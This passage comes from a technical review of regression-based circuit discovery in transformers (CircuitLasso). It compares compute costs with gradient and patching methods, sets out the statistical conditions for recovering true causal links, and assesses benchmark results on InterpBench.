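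For the 8,551 CoLA sentences and GPT-2 small's 32,768 features per layer, one round over all 11 pairs of adjacent layers takes

$$11 \times 8{,}551 \times 32{,}768^2 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{14}$$

multiplications. If a sentence has 10 tokens on average, running GPT-2 small once over the whole dataset takes about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations. One round therefore costs about as much as 7 forward passes over the data, or 28 in matching units.

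The next table compares the compute each method needs per sentence, measured in forward passes. The figures are calculated from the formulas and don't include any savings from sparsity.

| Method | What it scores | Forward passes per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | features | 4 |
| Regression, $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ | links between adjacent layers | 70 |
| Regression, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | links between adjacent layers | 7,000 |
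| Activation patching | features | 390,000 |
| Gradients | links between adjacent layers | 720,000 |
| Activation patching | links between adjacent layers | 12 billion |

So regression takes far more computation than scoring the features with gradients, and far less than scoring all the links with them. At an A100's peak rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19.5 trillion operations per second, and with operations counted in the same units, a round of regression would take about 21 seconds and 1,000 rounds just under 6 hours. Scoring every link with gradients would take about 6 days. The memory needed for regression is also manageable. The weights for one pair of layers take up 4.3 gigabytes, and the solver can fit the receiving features in batches because each has its own regression.

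Sparsity reduces the computation that gradient attribution needs, because most features are zero on most sentences. If 50 features per layer are active at each token, a 10-token sentence has at most 500 active features per layer, and gradients need at most 5,500 backward passes instead of 360,448. If 100 features pass the threshold that Marks and colleagues use, gradients would need about 100 backward passes, which take as much computation as 200 forward passes. That is much less than the 7,000 for regression at the strict tolerance, but more than the 70 at the loose one.

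Regression can also skip the zeros. At most 1.5% of the recorded values would be nonzero in this example, so a solver that did this would need about a tenth of a forward pass per round instead of 7, or about 100 forward passes for 1,000 rounds. The real saving would be smaller, because GPUs are much less efficient at multiplying sparse matrices than full ones. When both methods use sparsity, the estimates are so close that we can no longer tell from the formulas which method needs less compute. Regression would still include all the features, while the thresholded search drops some before any links are evaluated.

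The table also compares the two methods on the same number of sentences, but they don't need the same number. A gradient method can return a circuit from a single pair of prompts, while a regression with 32,768 predictors needs thousands of sentences to have much chance of finding the right ones. At the strict tolerance, and ignoring sparsity, the regression on all 8,551 sentences takes about as much compute as scoring every link with gradients on 80 sentences. Gradients therefore take less compute when a researcher wants to explain a handful of predictions, but regression probably takes less when the goal is a single set of links for a large dataset. The regression weights can then be combined with the activations on a new sentence, which takes one forward pass.

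### Measured times

Yin and colleagues timed the methods on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of transformers with known circuits. They used one A100 and averaged over three trials.

| Method | Mean time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Regression, linear | 16.3 |
| EAP | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 49.1 |
| Regression, nonlinear | about 60 |

The linear regression was 2.1 times as fast as EAP and 3 times as fast as EAP-IG. The nonlinear version took 3.7 times as long as the linear one and was slower than EAP-IG in most cases.

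Most of the difference in running time may not come from passes through the model. With 5 steps, EAP-IG should need about four times as much model computation as EAP, but it took only 1.5 times as long. If it did use 5 steps, the two times imply that about 29 seconds of every gradient run was spent on work that doesn't depend on the number of passes, such as setting up the graph. That is longer than the regression's whole running time. A faster implementation of EAP could therefore remove much of the difference, or even make EAP faster than the regression.

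Other timings suggest that such an implementation is possible. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that scoring all 32,491 links of GPT-2 small on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG on an L40S GPU. These times aren't directly comparable with the InterpBench times, because the GPUs and models differ and the number of prompts may too. Times this short are also a poor guide to the amount of computation. In the same test, a correction with five steps took 4.5 seconds, while the version with one step took 5.8.

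Yin and colleagues left out relevance patching, saying it has the same runtime as EAP-IG. This seems to be wrong, since relevance patching needs only a single backward pass, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Its runtime should therefore be closer to that of plain EAP, so the regression's speed advantage over it should be smaller than over EAP-IG.

The largest measured advantage is on a task where a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. The baseline, SHIFT (a procedure from Marks and colleagues), uses gradients to find a circuit of SAE features. A person then picks out the features related to gender, and the researchers switch them off. In the regression version, the person chooses from the features with the largest weights. In the retrained variants, the researchers also refit the classifier afterwards. The times are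 in seconds and exclude manual work.

| Model | SHIFT | Regression | SHIFT, retrained | Regression, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 257.6 | 36.5 | 356.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371.2 | 47.2 | 476.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908.4 | 107.4 | 1,056.0 | 125.2 |

Without retraining, the regression was 7 times as fast as SHIFT on the smallest model and 8.5 times as fast on the largest. But it solved a much smaller problem, fitting one label to the features of a single layer. This takes $O(MD/\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ time and amounts to training a sparse linear classifier. SHIFT searched for a circuit across many layers. Its integrated gradients interpolate the activations stage by stage, so with the original 10 steps they need at least 60 forward and backward passes per example even in Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers.

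Fitting links between two layers of Gemma-2-9B would mean predicting 28,672 features instead of one label, so each round would take 28,672 times as much computation. The 107 seconds are therefore no guide to how long a multilayer circuit would take. They may not even reflect how long the one-layer regression itself took. The time tripled between Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-9B although the number of predictors fell from 32,768 to 28,672, which suggests that most of the time was spent running the language model.

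Yin and colleagues report no runtime for the layer-by-layer regressions on CoLA, where the regression does find links between features. That runtime would be the most direct test of their claim that regression makes circuits of SAE features practical to compute.

For the profession task, human time probably matters more than computing time. On Gemma-2-9B, the regression selected 59 features and SHIFT selected 71. At a minute per feature, someone would need about an hour to go through either list, while the regression saves 13 minutes of computation.

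## The conditions under which regression recovers the true dependencies

Saving computation only helps if the regression finds links that the network uses. Yin and colleagues don't claim to meet the conditions that would guarantee this. The conditions still matter because each one leads to a particular kind of error when it isn't met. Some of these errors hide real links, and others create false links that can be as strong as the real ones.

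### When regression weights equal direct effects

Let $c$ be the component whose inputs we want to find, and let the vector $x$ hold the other recorded components, all measured from their averages. Regression recovers the direct effects on $c$ under four conditions:

- Known order: everything in $x$ comes before $c$ in the computation.
- Complete inputs: $x$ includes everything that $c$ reads directly. It may also include components that $c$ ignores.
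- Linearity: the network computes $c = \beta^\top x + r$, where the leftover $r$ doesn't respond to changes in $x$ and is uncorrelated with $x$ across prompts.
- Separate variation: the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of $x$ is invertible, which means that no recorded component is an exact weighted sum of the others.

Here $\beta_j$ is the direct effect of $x_j$, which is how much $c$ rises when we raise $x_j$ by 1 and hold the other components fixed. It is zero if $c$ does not depend directly on $x_j$.

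With unlimited prompts, least squares chooses the weights $w$ that leave an error uncorrelated with every predictor, so $\Sigma w = \operatorname{Cov}(x, c)$. Substituting the formula for $c$ gives

$$\Sigma w = \operatorname{Cov}(x,\; \beta^\top x + r) = \Sigma\beta + \operatorname{Cov}(x, r) = \Sigma\beta .$$

Since $\Sigma$ is invertible, $w = \beta$.

Recordings can't fully confirm the linearity condition. Whatever the network does, least squares splits a variable into a weighted sum of the predictors and a residual that is uncorrelated with them. An uncorrelated residual is therefore no evidence that the weights are causal effects. For the weights to be causal effects, the residual must stay the same when someone intervenes to change $x$.

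Total effects follow from the direct ones. Shojaie and Michailidis show that if the matrix $W$ holds all the direct effects, the total effects are

$$I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I - W)^{-1},$$

where each power of $W$ adds the routes with one more link. In the toy network from the first section, B has a direct effect of −1 on A and another route through C worth 1 × 2. The total is 1, as before. So a researcher who meets the conditions can calculate the effect of a patch without running one.

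### Routes that cancel

Many methods for finding causal graphs also require faithfulness, which means that two variables are statistically independent, with or without holding others fixed, only when the structure of the graph makes them so. This rules out cases where different routes between two variables cancel exactly.

The proof above doesn't assume faithfulness. In the variant of the toy network where $C = B + v$ and $A = C - B$, the two routes from B to A cancel, so A equals $v$ and has zero correlation with B. A method that keeps only correlated pairs would miss the link from B to A. The PC algorithm, a standard search that deletes a link as soon as the two variables appear independent in any test, would miss it too. Regressing A on both B and C still gives the correct weights, −1 and 1.

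This is an advantage in language models, where self-repair gives a component's direct and indirect effects opposite signs. But it depends on recording the components that do the repair. If C is missing from the recording, regression gives B a weight of zero as well.

### One example with each condition broken

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two independent properties of the prompt, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Three components compute

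$$a = x_1, \qquad b = x_1 + x_2, \qquad c = 2b .$$

Components $a$ and $b$ each read the prompt separately, and $c$ reads only $b$, so changing $a$ does not affect $c$. But $a$ and $c$ still have a correlation of $2/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.71, because both depend on $x_1$. Regressing $c$ on $a$ and $b$ gives the correct weights, 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$.

If the recording omits $b$, the weight on $a$ becomes 2, the same size as the real link from $b$, so a sparsity penalty can't remove one without the other. This violates causal sufficiency, the condition that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones.

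Even when we record $b$, causal sufficiency fails one step earlier. Regressing $b$ on $a$ gives a weight of 1, although $b$ doesn't read $a$, because $x_1$ is an unmeasured common cause of both. Recording $x_1$ as well doesn't solve the problem, because $a$ is an exact copy of it and the regression can't determine which of the two $b$ reads.

The same thing happens if every prompt has $x_2 = 0$. Then $a$ and $b$ are always equal, and any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. The Lasso doesn't determine which weights are correct, since (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) all have the same penalty.

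Finally, suppose the prompts are the original ones, but $c = b^2$ and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed. Regression gives both $a$ and $b$ a weight of zero, because $c$ rises by the same amount whether $b$ moves above or below zero, so the best straight line is flat. Yet an intervention that moves $b$ from 0 to 2 raises $c$ from 0 to 4.

### What a layer reads

The order of computation is the easiest condition to meet in a transformer, because the architecture fixes it, but the regression has to follow the order used by the particular model. Pythia models, for example, run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so a regression that lets a layer's attention output predict its MLP output would allow links that can't exist.

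A regression between adjacent layers could also, in principle, include every direct input without going back to the start of the network. Joshi and colleagues write each layer's activations as a function of the previous layer's activations alone. The whole residual stream at one layer, across all token positions, screens off the earlier layers, meaning that once we know it, they provide no further information about later ones. For a ten-token sentence in GPT-2 small, the stream at one layer consists of 7,680 numbers.

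When CircuitLasso works with SAE features, it does not record the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, but the next layer still receives that part. The unrecorded part can be related both to the recorded features and to what the next layer computes, so it can act as an unmeasured common cause.

When the true input is recorded imperfectly, regression shifts some of its weight to anything correlated with it. In the example above, suppose we record $b$ with an independent error whose variance is equal to 15% of $b$'s, the top of the range that Marks and colleagues found for what their SAEs left out. The weight on $b$ then falls from 2 to 1.54, and $a$ gets a false weight of 0.46. With an error of 1%, the false weight is only 0.04. Real SAE errors aren't independent noise, so the false weight could be larger or smaller.

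A dictionary can also lack a feature. Lin and Liu point out that SAE papers usually assume, without saying so, that the SAE captures every causally relevant feature, an assumption they call feature completeness. They cite an experiment in which Patrick Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one. Some of those features may not affect anything, but if any do, a regression on the smaller dictionary would have to attribute their influence to other features.

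### Averaging over tokens

CircuitLasso's averaging over tokens removes more of the information that the next layer uses. Biologists face a similar problem when they measure gene activity in a tissue sample that mixes many cells. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) shows that averaging preserves conditional independence when the relations between variables are linear, but generally not when they are nonlinear.

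Suppose $c = b^2$ at every token. In one two-token sentence $b$ is 1 and 1, and in another it is 0 and 2. The average of $b$ is 1 in both sentences, but the average of $c$ is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Because the average of $b$ doesn't determine the average of $c$, any other feature that happens to distinguish the two sentences will improve the prediction and can receive a link to $c$.

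Averaging over positions causes problems with attention even without this kind of curvature. A head's output at each position is a weighted sum over the words it attends to, so the average output over all positions weights each word in proportion to the total attention it received. A plain average of the inputs weights every word equally, so it matches the average output only if the head attends to all words equally. A head that does this is of little use for finding a particular word, such as the subject of a verb.

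The circuit that Yin and colleagues found in GPT-2 small may contain an error of this sort, a link from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They call the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. But the predictors included the layer-11 feature for "himself", and a regression that meets the conditions above should give no weight to a concept that merely accompanies the true inputs. If the link is false, some condition must have failed. Averaging is a plausible cause because it combines features that were active at different words, though SAE error or the Lasso's penalty could also be responsible.

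### Predictors that move together

In most statistical work, every variable has some random variation of its own. Shojaie and Michailidis formalize this by assuming that each variable keeps a minimum variance after we account for all earlier variables. This requirement keeps the covariance matrix invertible.

A transformer's activations are deterministic, so given the full residual stream at one layer, anything the next layer computes has no remaining variance. The assumption that some variance remains therefore fails worst when the recording captures the full stream.

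Suppose we add to the example a component $d$ that copies $c$. If we regress $d$ on $a$, $b$ and $c$, the covariance matrix is singular because $c$ is always twice $b$, so we cannot tell from the data whether $d$ reads $b$ or $c$. If we scale the predictors to the same length, as Yin and colleagues do, $b$ and $c$ become identical, and the Lasso objective has the same value whichever one we use to predict $d$.

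In a network made entirely of linear steps, every activation would be a weighted sum of the original inputs, so there could be no more linearly independent predictors than inputs. A regression with more predictors than that would have a covariance matrix that can't be inverted. A transformer partly avoids this problem because its steps are nonlinear. For example, $b^2$ depends completely on $b$ but isn't a multiple of it, so both can enter a regression. But the nonlinearity that helps keep the covariance matrix invertible also violates the linearity condition, so no transformer can fully satisfy all the conditions when the predictors come from many layers.

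The residual stream adds exact linear dependencies even in a nonlinear model, because its value after each layer is a sum. Recording that sum together with all its parts makes the covariance matrix singular. Recording either the parts or the sum, as Yin and colleagues do, avoids this. However, the parts include the token embeddings, and if those are left out, an input is missing again.

Predictors that are nearly copies of each other also cause difficulty. Suppose $x_2$ in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, so that $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.995, and suppose $c$ includes a little independent noise. Estimating the weight on $b$ to the same precision then takes 100 times as many prompts, because only the part of $b$ that differs from $a$ provides information about that weight.

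The choice of prompts determines which links the regression can find, because all the variation comes from the prompts. Joshi and colleagues make this point about concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them. Benchmark prompts often follow a template that deliberately keeps many properties constant. More varied text would help, but some properties occur together in nearly all natural text. A patch can change one component without changing another that usually varies with it, while a recording contains such a case only if some prompt happens to produce it. In an extreme example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate gives a weight of 1, although changing that coordinate has no effect.

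### Links that a straight line misses

For normally distributed inputs with an invertible covariance matrix, there is an exact answer to what a linear regression measures in a nonlinear network. Guo and colleagues use a classical result, due to Charles Stein and others, which says that each regression weight equals the average of the corresponding gradient over the inputs:

$$w = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x)\right], \qquad \text{where } c = f(x).$$

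When $c = b^2$, the gradient with respect to $b$ is $2b$, which averages zero because $b$ does, so regression gives $b$ no weight even though $c$ depends on it. The gradient with respect to $a$ is zero everywhere, so $a$ correctly gets no weight. With normal inputs, nonlinearity can therefore cause regression to miss a real dependency but not to report a false one.

Yin and colleagues defend the linear model by arguing that a true dependency has a nonzero regression coefficient except in special cases that a small change would upset. The squared example supports this literal claim. If we shift the mean of $b$ from 0 to 0.1, the average gradient becomes 0.2 and the link reappears. But a straight-line fit on $b$ still explains only about 1% of the variance in $c$, although $b$ determines $c$ completely. A method that removes weak links can therefore miss a true dependency whose coefficient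 is nonzero but small.

SAE features make some cases easier because they are never negative, so a feature can't raise the target equally at positive and negative values. If the target rises steadily with a single feature, a regression on that feature always has a positive slope.

Dependencies on combinations of features are harder to recover by regression. Suppose $c$ is 1 when two features are both active and 0 otherwise, and each feature is active on 1% of prompts, independently of the other. The regression weight on each feature equals the probability that the other is active, which is 0.01, and together the two weights explain about 2% of the variance in $c$. Yet switching on one feature while the other is active changes $c$ from 0 to 1. This kind of dependency is ordinary, and it becomes harder to detect as the features become rarer.

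Attention works largely through such combinations, because the weight a head gives to a word multiplies the information it copies from that word. Something that affects only the query can completely change what the head copies, but in a different direction on each prompt, so its average effect might be close to zero.

Normalisation, which the model applies before each attention layer and MLP block, is another source of nonlinearity. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length makes its first coordinate 0.6. If a component raises the second coordinate from 4 to 8, the normalised first coordinate falls to 0.35, even though the component added nothing to it. Every component that writes to the stream can therefore slightly affect everything that later layers read.

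Gradient methods also use straight-line approximations, but they make a new one for each prompt, whereas regression fits one set of weights to all prompts. If a link had a slope of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, it would show up clearly in the gradients for single prompts, but its regression weight would be close to zero.

The claim about nonzero coefficients also says nothing about false links. Suppose a property $x$ of the prompt takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. One component computes $b = x$, another computes $a = |x|$, and $c = \max(0, b)$, as a typical neuron would. Component $c$ reads only $b$. But

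$$\max(0, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|b|,$$

so the regression gives $a$ and $b$ equal weights of one half and fits perfectly. All direct inputs are in the recording, the order is correct and the covariance matrix is invertible. More prompts won't remove the false link. The protection that normal distributions provide doesn't apply here, and it doesn't apply to SAE features either, since they are zero on most inputs.

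How much this matters depends on how far real networks depart from linearity over the range of ordinary prompts. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from changing the most relevant neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, alone and in pairs, on an English–French task. The effects on the output were nonlinear and differed from neuron to neuron, and first-order estimates didn't reliably pick out neurons with a positive effect. But these effects pass through many layers before reaching the output, and a single step between adjacent layers could be closer to linear. Yin and colleagues' nonlinear variant also found nearly the same links as the linear one, which suggests that nonlinearity hid few links on the tasks they tried.

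### When the Lasso keeps the wrong predictor

Everything so far concerns least squares with unlimited data. When there are more SAE features than sentences, as in the grammar experiment, least squares has no unique solution. The Lasso can still find the right inputs if only a few weights are truly nonzero and some further conditions hold.

The best known is the irrepresentable condition. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that it is almost necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to select the right predictors of a linear relation as the data grow. (They proved necessity only when the number of predictors stays fixed.) Let $C_{11}$ be the covariance matrix of the true inputs, $C_{21}$ the covariances between the irrelevant predictors and the true inputs, and $\beta_1$ the true weights. The condition is that every entry of

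$$\left|\,C_{21}\, C_{11}^{-1}\, \operatorname{sign}(\beta_1)\right|$$

is less than 1. To check it for one irrelevant predictor, regress that predictor on the true inputs, reverse the sign of each weight whose input has a negative effect on the target, and add up the results. The sum must lie between −1 and 1.

The $a$–$b$–$c$ example passes. After scaling both predictors to the same variance, the weight of $a$ on $b$ is 0.71. Trouble starts when an irrelevant component resembles several true inputs at once. Suppose $c = b_1 + b_2$, where the two inputs are independent with variance 1, and an irrelevant component is

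$$g = 0.6\,b_1 + 0.6\,b_2 + \text{independent noise},$$

with enough noise to give $g$ a variance of 1. The sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. With unlimited prompts and a small penalty $\lambda$, the Lasso gives $b_1$ and $b_2$ weights of about $1 - 0.71\lambda$ each and gives $g$ a weight of about $0.36\lambda$. The false link disappears only if there is no penalty at all. For $\lambda$ between 1.4 and 2.4, the Lasso drops both real inputs and keeps only $g$, because one weight on $g$ is a cheaper way to predict $c$ than two weights on the real inputs.

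SAE dictionaries probably contain many groups like this, such as a general food feature alongside separate features for fruit and bread. Guo and colleagues mention that SAEs can spread one concept over several features whose activations depend on one another. Nobody can check the irrepresentable condition directly in such a dictionary because the true inputs are unknown, but one could check whether it holds for plausible sets of inputs.

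The failure is less serious if researchers rank links by weight instead of keeping every nonzero one. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights in the example are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, so $g$ comes last. A simple repair, the adaptive Lasso, fits the regression twice and gives predictors with small weights in the first fit a larger penalty in the second. Here the penalty would be 14 times the standard one for $g$ and 1.2 times for each real input, and $g$ would drop out. Shojaie and Michailidis prove that this version recovers the graph without the irrepresentable condition, provided that the true graph is sparser than the ordinary Lasso requires. CircuitLasso uses the ordinary Lasso, and a second fit would roughly double the regression time.

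### How small an effect the Lasso can find

Real effects must also be large enough to stand out from chance correlations. Zhao and Yu require the smallest true weight to stay well above $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of prompts $n$ grows.

Shojaie and Michailidis set the penalty according to the number of possible links and the acceptable chance of a certain kind of false link. As a rough illustration, for the 1.07 billion possible links between two layers of GPT-2 small's SAE features, 8,551 prompts and a 10% chance of such an error, their formula gives a penalty of 0.14 for variables scaled to variance 1. If the predictors are uncorrelated, this penalty removes any link with a weight below 0.07.

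The guarantee that comes with this rule limits the chance of connecting two variables when neither influences the other and they have no common cause. It covers almost no pair of activations in a transformer, because nearly all of them share the prompt as a common cause. Shojaie and Michailidis also warn that the penalty with the best predictive accuracy may be a poor choice for recovering the graph. Yin and colleagues chose the penalty for their grammar probe by predictive accuracy, which is reasonable for a classifier but doesn't show that the probe selected the right features.

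A dependency skeleton is sparse only if it leaves out effects below some minimum size. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so 32,768 feature directions can't all be perpendicular, and two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. A feature in one layer is therefore likely to push nearly every feature in the next layer slightly up or down, unless the SAE rounds the effect to zero. Without a cutoff, the skeleton might include almost every possible connection. Two researchers who choose different cutoffs can get different skeletons and both be right.

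### How many prompts the Lasso needs

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how much data the Lasso needs to recover all the true inputs. Let $p$ be the number of predictors and $s$ the number of true inputs. If the predictors are independent and normally distributed, and the noise is normal too, the threshold is

$$n = 2s\,\log(p - s) + s + 1 .$$

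In large problems, the Lasso almost always succeeds with more data than this, given a suitable penalty and large enough effects, and almost always fails with less. In Wainwright's simulations with 128 to 512 predictors, the chance of success rose steeply near the predicted amount of data.

For 32,768 predictors and 8,551 prompts, the formula allows up to 392 true inputs per feature. That seems like more than enough if each feature depends strongly on only a few dozen others. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) found that the same threshold applies even when most entries in the data are zero, as they are for SAE features, but the zeros in that result fall at random. SAE features tend to be active together, and a feature active in 0.1% of the prompts would appear in only about nine of them.

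Correlated predictors can raise the requirement a great deal. For them, Wainwright's guarantee multiplies the first term by

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{\epsilon^2\, C_{\min}},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix, $C_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues for the true inputs alone, and $\epsilon$ is the margin by which a strict form of the irrepresentable condition holds. If the first is 10 times the second and the margin is 0.5, the factor is 40, and 8,551 prompts are enough to guarantee recovery for only 10 inputs instead of 392. The Lasso may do better than the guarantee, but the theorem no longer says so.

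When there is no noise, related methods can recover many more inputs from the same number of observations. Regression on activations may not get this benefit even though activations are deterministic, because whatever a weighted sum can't reproduce acts like noise. This error is also harder to handle than the noise in the theorems, because it depends on the predictors. The figure of 392 is therefore best read as a limit for an ideal case that SAE features don't satisfy.

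The table sets out where each condition stands when someone applies regression to a transformer.

| Condition | Status in a transformer | Error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known order | Holds by design | Reversed links, and false links between components that feed the same target |
| All direct inputs recorded (includes causal sufficiency) | Possible with the full residual stream at every position; fails with SAE features and token averages | False links, sometimes as strong as real ones |
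| No cancelling routes (faithfulness) | Often doubtful because of self-repair, but not needed when the regression includes all inputs | Methods based on simple correlation miss real links |
| Linear relations | Fails for attention, normalisation and neurons; may hold roughly between adjacent layers | Missed links, especially for combinations of rare features; also false links when inputs aren't normally distributed |
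| Invertible covariance | Fails if the recording includes a sum and all its parts, or if the prompts vary too little | Several sets of links fit equally well |
| Irrepresentable condition | Unknown; doubtful for SAE features with overlapping meanings | False links that more prompts don't remove |
| Minimum effect size | Fails for the many slight effects between features | Missed weak links, and a skeleton that depends on the cutoff |
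| Enough prompts | In the ideal case, 8,551 prompts allow 392 inputs per feature; correlated features may allow far fewer | Both missed and false links |

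## How regression circuits compare with known circuits and on practical tasks

We can use the conditions in the last section to predict what kinds of errors regression will make, but not how many. To count them, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. Yin and colleagues ran CircuitLasso on 17 such networks and found that it made about as many errors as EAP-IG. Where they break down the errors, both methods missed about half of the true links or more.

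### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

The networks come from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 carry out short programs, such as flagging spam by its keywords or checking whether a word has an odd number of letters. The other performs a simplified version of the IOI task.

For each program, Gupta and colleagues first compile a reference transformer that runs it exactly. Most of the reference's weights are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained network. They therefore assign each working part of the reference to a component of a new network, and train the new network to meet three goals:

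1. It gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. If one replaces an assigned component's activation with its value from another input, and does the same in the reference, both networks give the same output.
3. Replacing the activation of any unassigned component leaves the output unchanged.

They added the third goal to an older training method. Without it, networks met the first two goals, but unassigned components still affected the output.

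Interventions therefore determine which components count as true here, so this is a fair test of whether regression can replace interventions. But regression is easier on these networks than on a language model, for two reasons. Gupta and colleagues say the third goal makes unassigned components constant on the task's inputs, so regression can't falsely link them to anything. They also sample the inputs at random, so properties of the input vary more independently than they do in natural text.

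### Counting the errors

Yin and colleagues ran three trials on each of the benchmark's 16 main program networks and on the IOI network. They scored each recovered graph by its structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of true links it misses plus the number of false links it contains. In the next table, precision is the share of reported links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that are reported. Both are averages over the 16 program networks. The second column of SHDs and the row for an empty graph (one with no links) are calculated from the per-task results.

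| Method | Mean SHD, all 17 | Mean SHD, 16 programs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | – | – |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 2.19 | 0.852 | 0.491 |
| Regression, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 0.705 | 0.398 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 0.514 | 0.299 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | – | 0 |

An empty graph does fairly well because the circuits are tiny. Its SHD is the number of true links, so a method beats it only if it reports more true links than false ones. Linear regression made 29% fewer errors than the empty graph, EAP-IG 34% fewer and EAP 7% fewer.

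The results vary a lot between tasks:

| Task | True links (SHD of an empty graph) | SHD, linear regression | SHD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the shares of opening and closing tokens | 8 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Extract the unique tokens | 8 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Track the fraction of tokens that are "x" | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Count words by length | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
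| Remove consecutive duplicates | 3 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Say whether numbers rise, fall or stay constant | 3 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Nine other tasks (mean) | 2 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Linear regression and EAP-IG had the same mean SHD on 12 of the 16 tasks, and EAP-IG did better on the other four. Both were worse than an empty graph on the unique-token and rising-or-falling tasks. On the rising-or-falling task, each missed all three true links and reported two false ones. No method recovered a complete circuit on any task.

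On the nine tasks with only two true links, EAP-IG always found exactly one. Regression found one on seven tasks and none on the other two. Eight of these nine circuits probably contain just one component, with one link in and one link out. In Gupta and colleagues' ablation tests, all the components of each of these eight circuits had exactly the same effect, as one would expect if there were only one. If so, half of the 16 tasks don't test whether a method can find a link between two internal components, which is the main purpose of the regression.

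The gap in average precision makes regression look worse than it was. According to the error breakdown, regression returned no links on three tasks, and the average counts each of these as zero precision. With the reported links from all 16 tasks pooled, 76% of regression's links were true, compared with 75% of EAP-IG's and 56% of EAP's. Regression's disadvantage is that it found fewer of the true links, 43% in the pooled count compared with 50% for EAP-IG.

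Missed links made up 81% of regression's errors. Yin and colleagues argue that false links are usually the bigger problem in practice. That seems right for someone who wants a few likely links to check by patching, but less convincing for someone who wants to switch a behaviour off, since the behaviour may continue through a missed link.

They reasonably describe the results as comparable accuracy, not statistical equivalence. The three trials varied very little, but they reused the same fixed networks, so they show that the result is repeatable, not that it would hold for other networks. Computing an SHD also requires a definite graph, and therefore a cutoff for each method, but they don't explain how they chose the cutoffs in the paper's description of the procedure. Gupta and colleagues avoided this choice in their own tests by scoring each method across many cutoffs.

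### How far these results carry over

The choice of inputs helped the regression somewhat. Its data are observational, but they include the corrupted prompts, which are deliberate variations of the inputs. The test therefore doesn't show how well regression would do on prompts not designed to bring out the behaviour.

Yin and colleagues compared their regression circuits with EAP but not with ACDC, which patches links one at a time. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on these networks, ACDC did best, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, and EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because of the training method, which would put EAP at a disadvantage. Beating EAP on these networks is therefore a weak result.

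The IOI network is missing from the per-task tables, but the averages imply that its SHD is about 16 for linear regression, 15.7 for EAP-IG and only 12 for EAP. Including this network raises regression's mean SHD from 2.35 to 3.16. The network is also much simpler than GPT-2 small, with six layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 64.

*MIB* provides a reason to expect different results on real language models. Its researchers trained their own network with a known IOI circuit and tested, among other methods, information flow routes, which trace contributions through ordinary runs without patching. Information flow routes and EAP-IG were equally good at separating true links from the rest, each with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71. The researchers then measured how far circuits of many sizes departed from the behaviour of real models on the IOI task, with 0 as the best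 score:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Patching every link did the reverse. It scored 0.28 on the network with the known circuit, worse than the 0.44 from random scores, but 0.02 on GPT-2 small, the best result of any method there. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may have hurt its results. Information flow routes don't use regression, so CircuitLasso might do better on a language model. Still, a tie with EAP-IG on a network built around a known circuit is not enough to predict a tie on a language model.

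The benchmark's lists of true links may also be incomplete. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, warn that running an InterpBench circuit with only its listed links can drop contributions that the reference computation uses. To reproduce the reference outputs, they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which increased the number of links from 30 to 587 in the largest case. Some links that count as false in the SHD could therefore be real, although many of the added connections may do nothing, and none of the ten networks they converted is among the 16 that Yin and colleagues used.

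Yin and colleagues also didn't report whether the regression circuits reproduce what these networks do. Such a test can reveal large differences between methods. On one of the networks that Geng and colleagues converted, EAP-IG circuits matched the full network's answers 100% of the time on average, compared with 26% for EAP circuits of the same size.

### Tracing grammatical features in GPT-2 small

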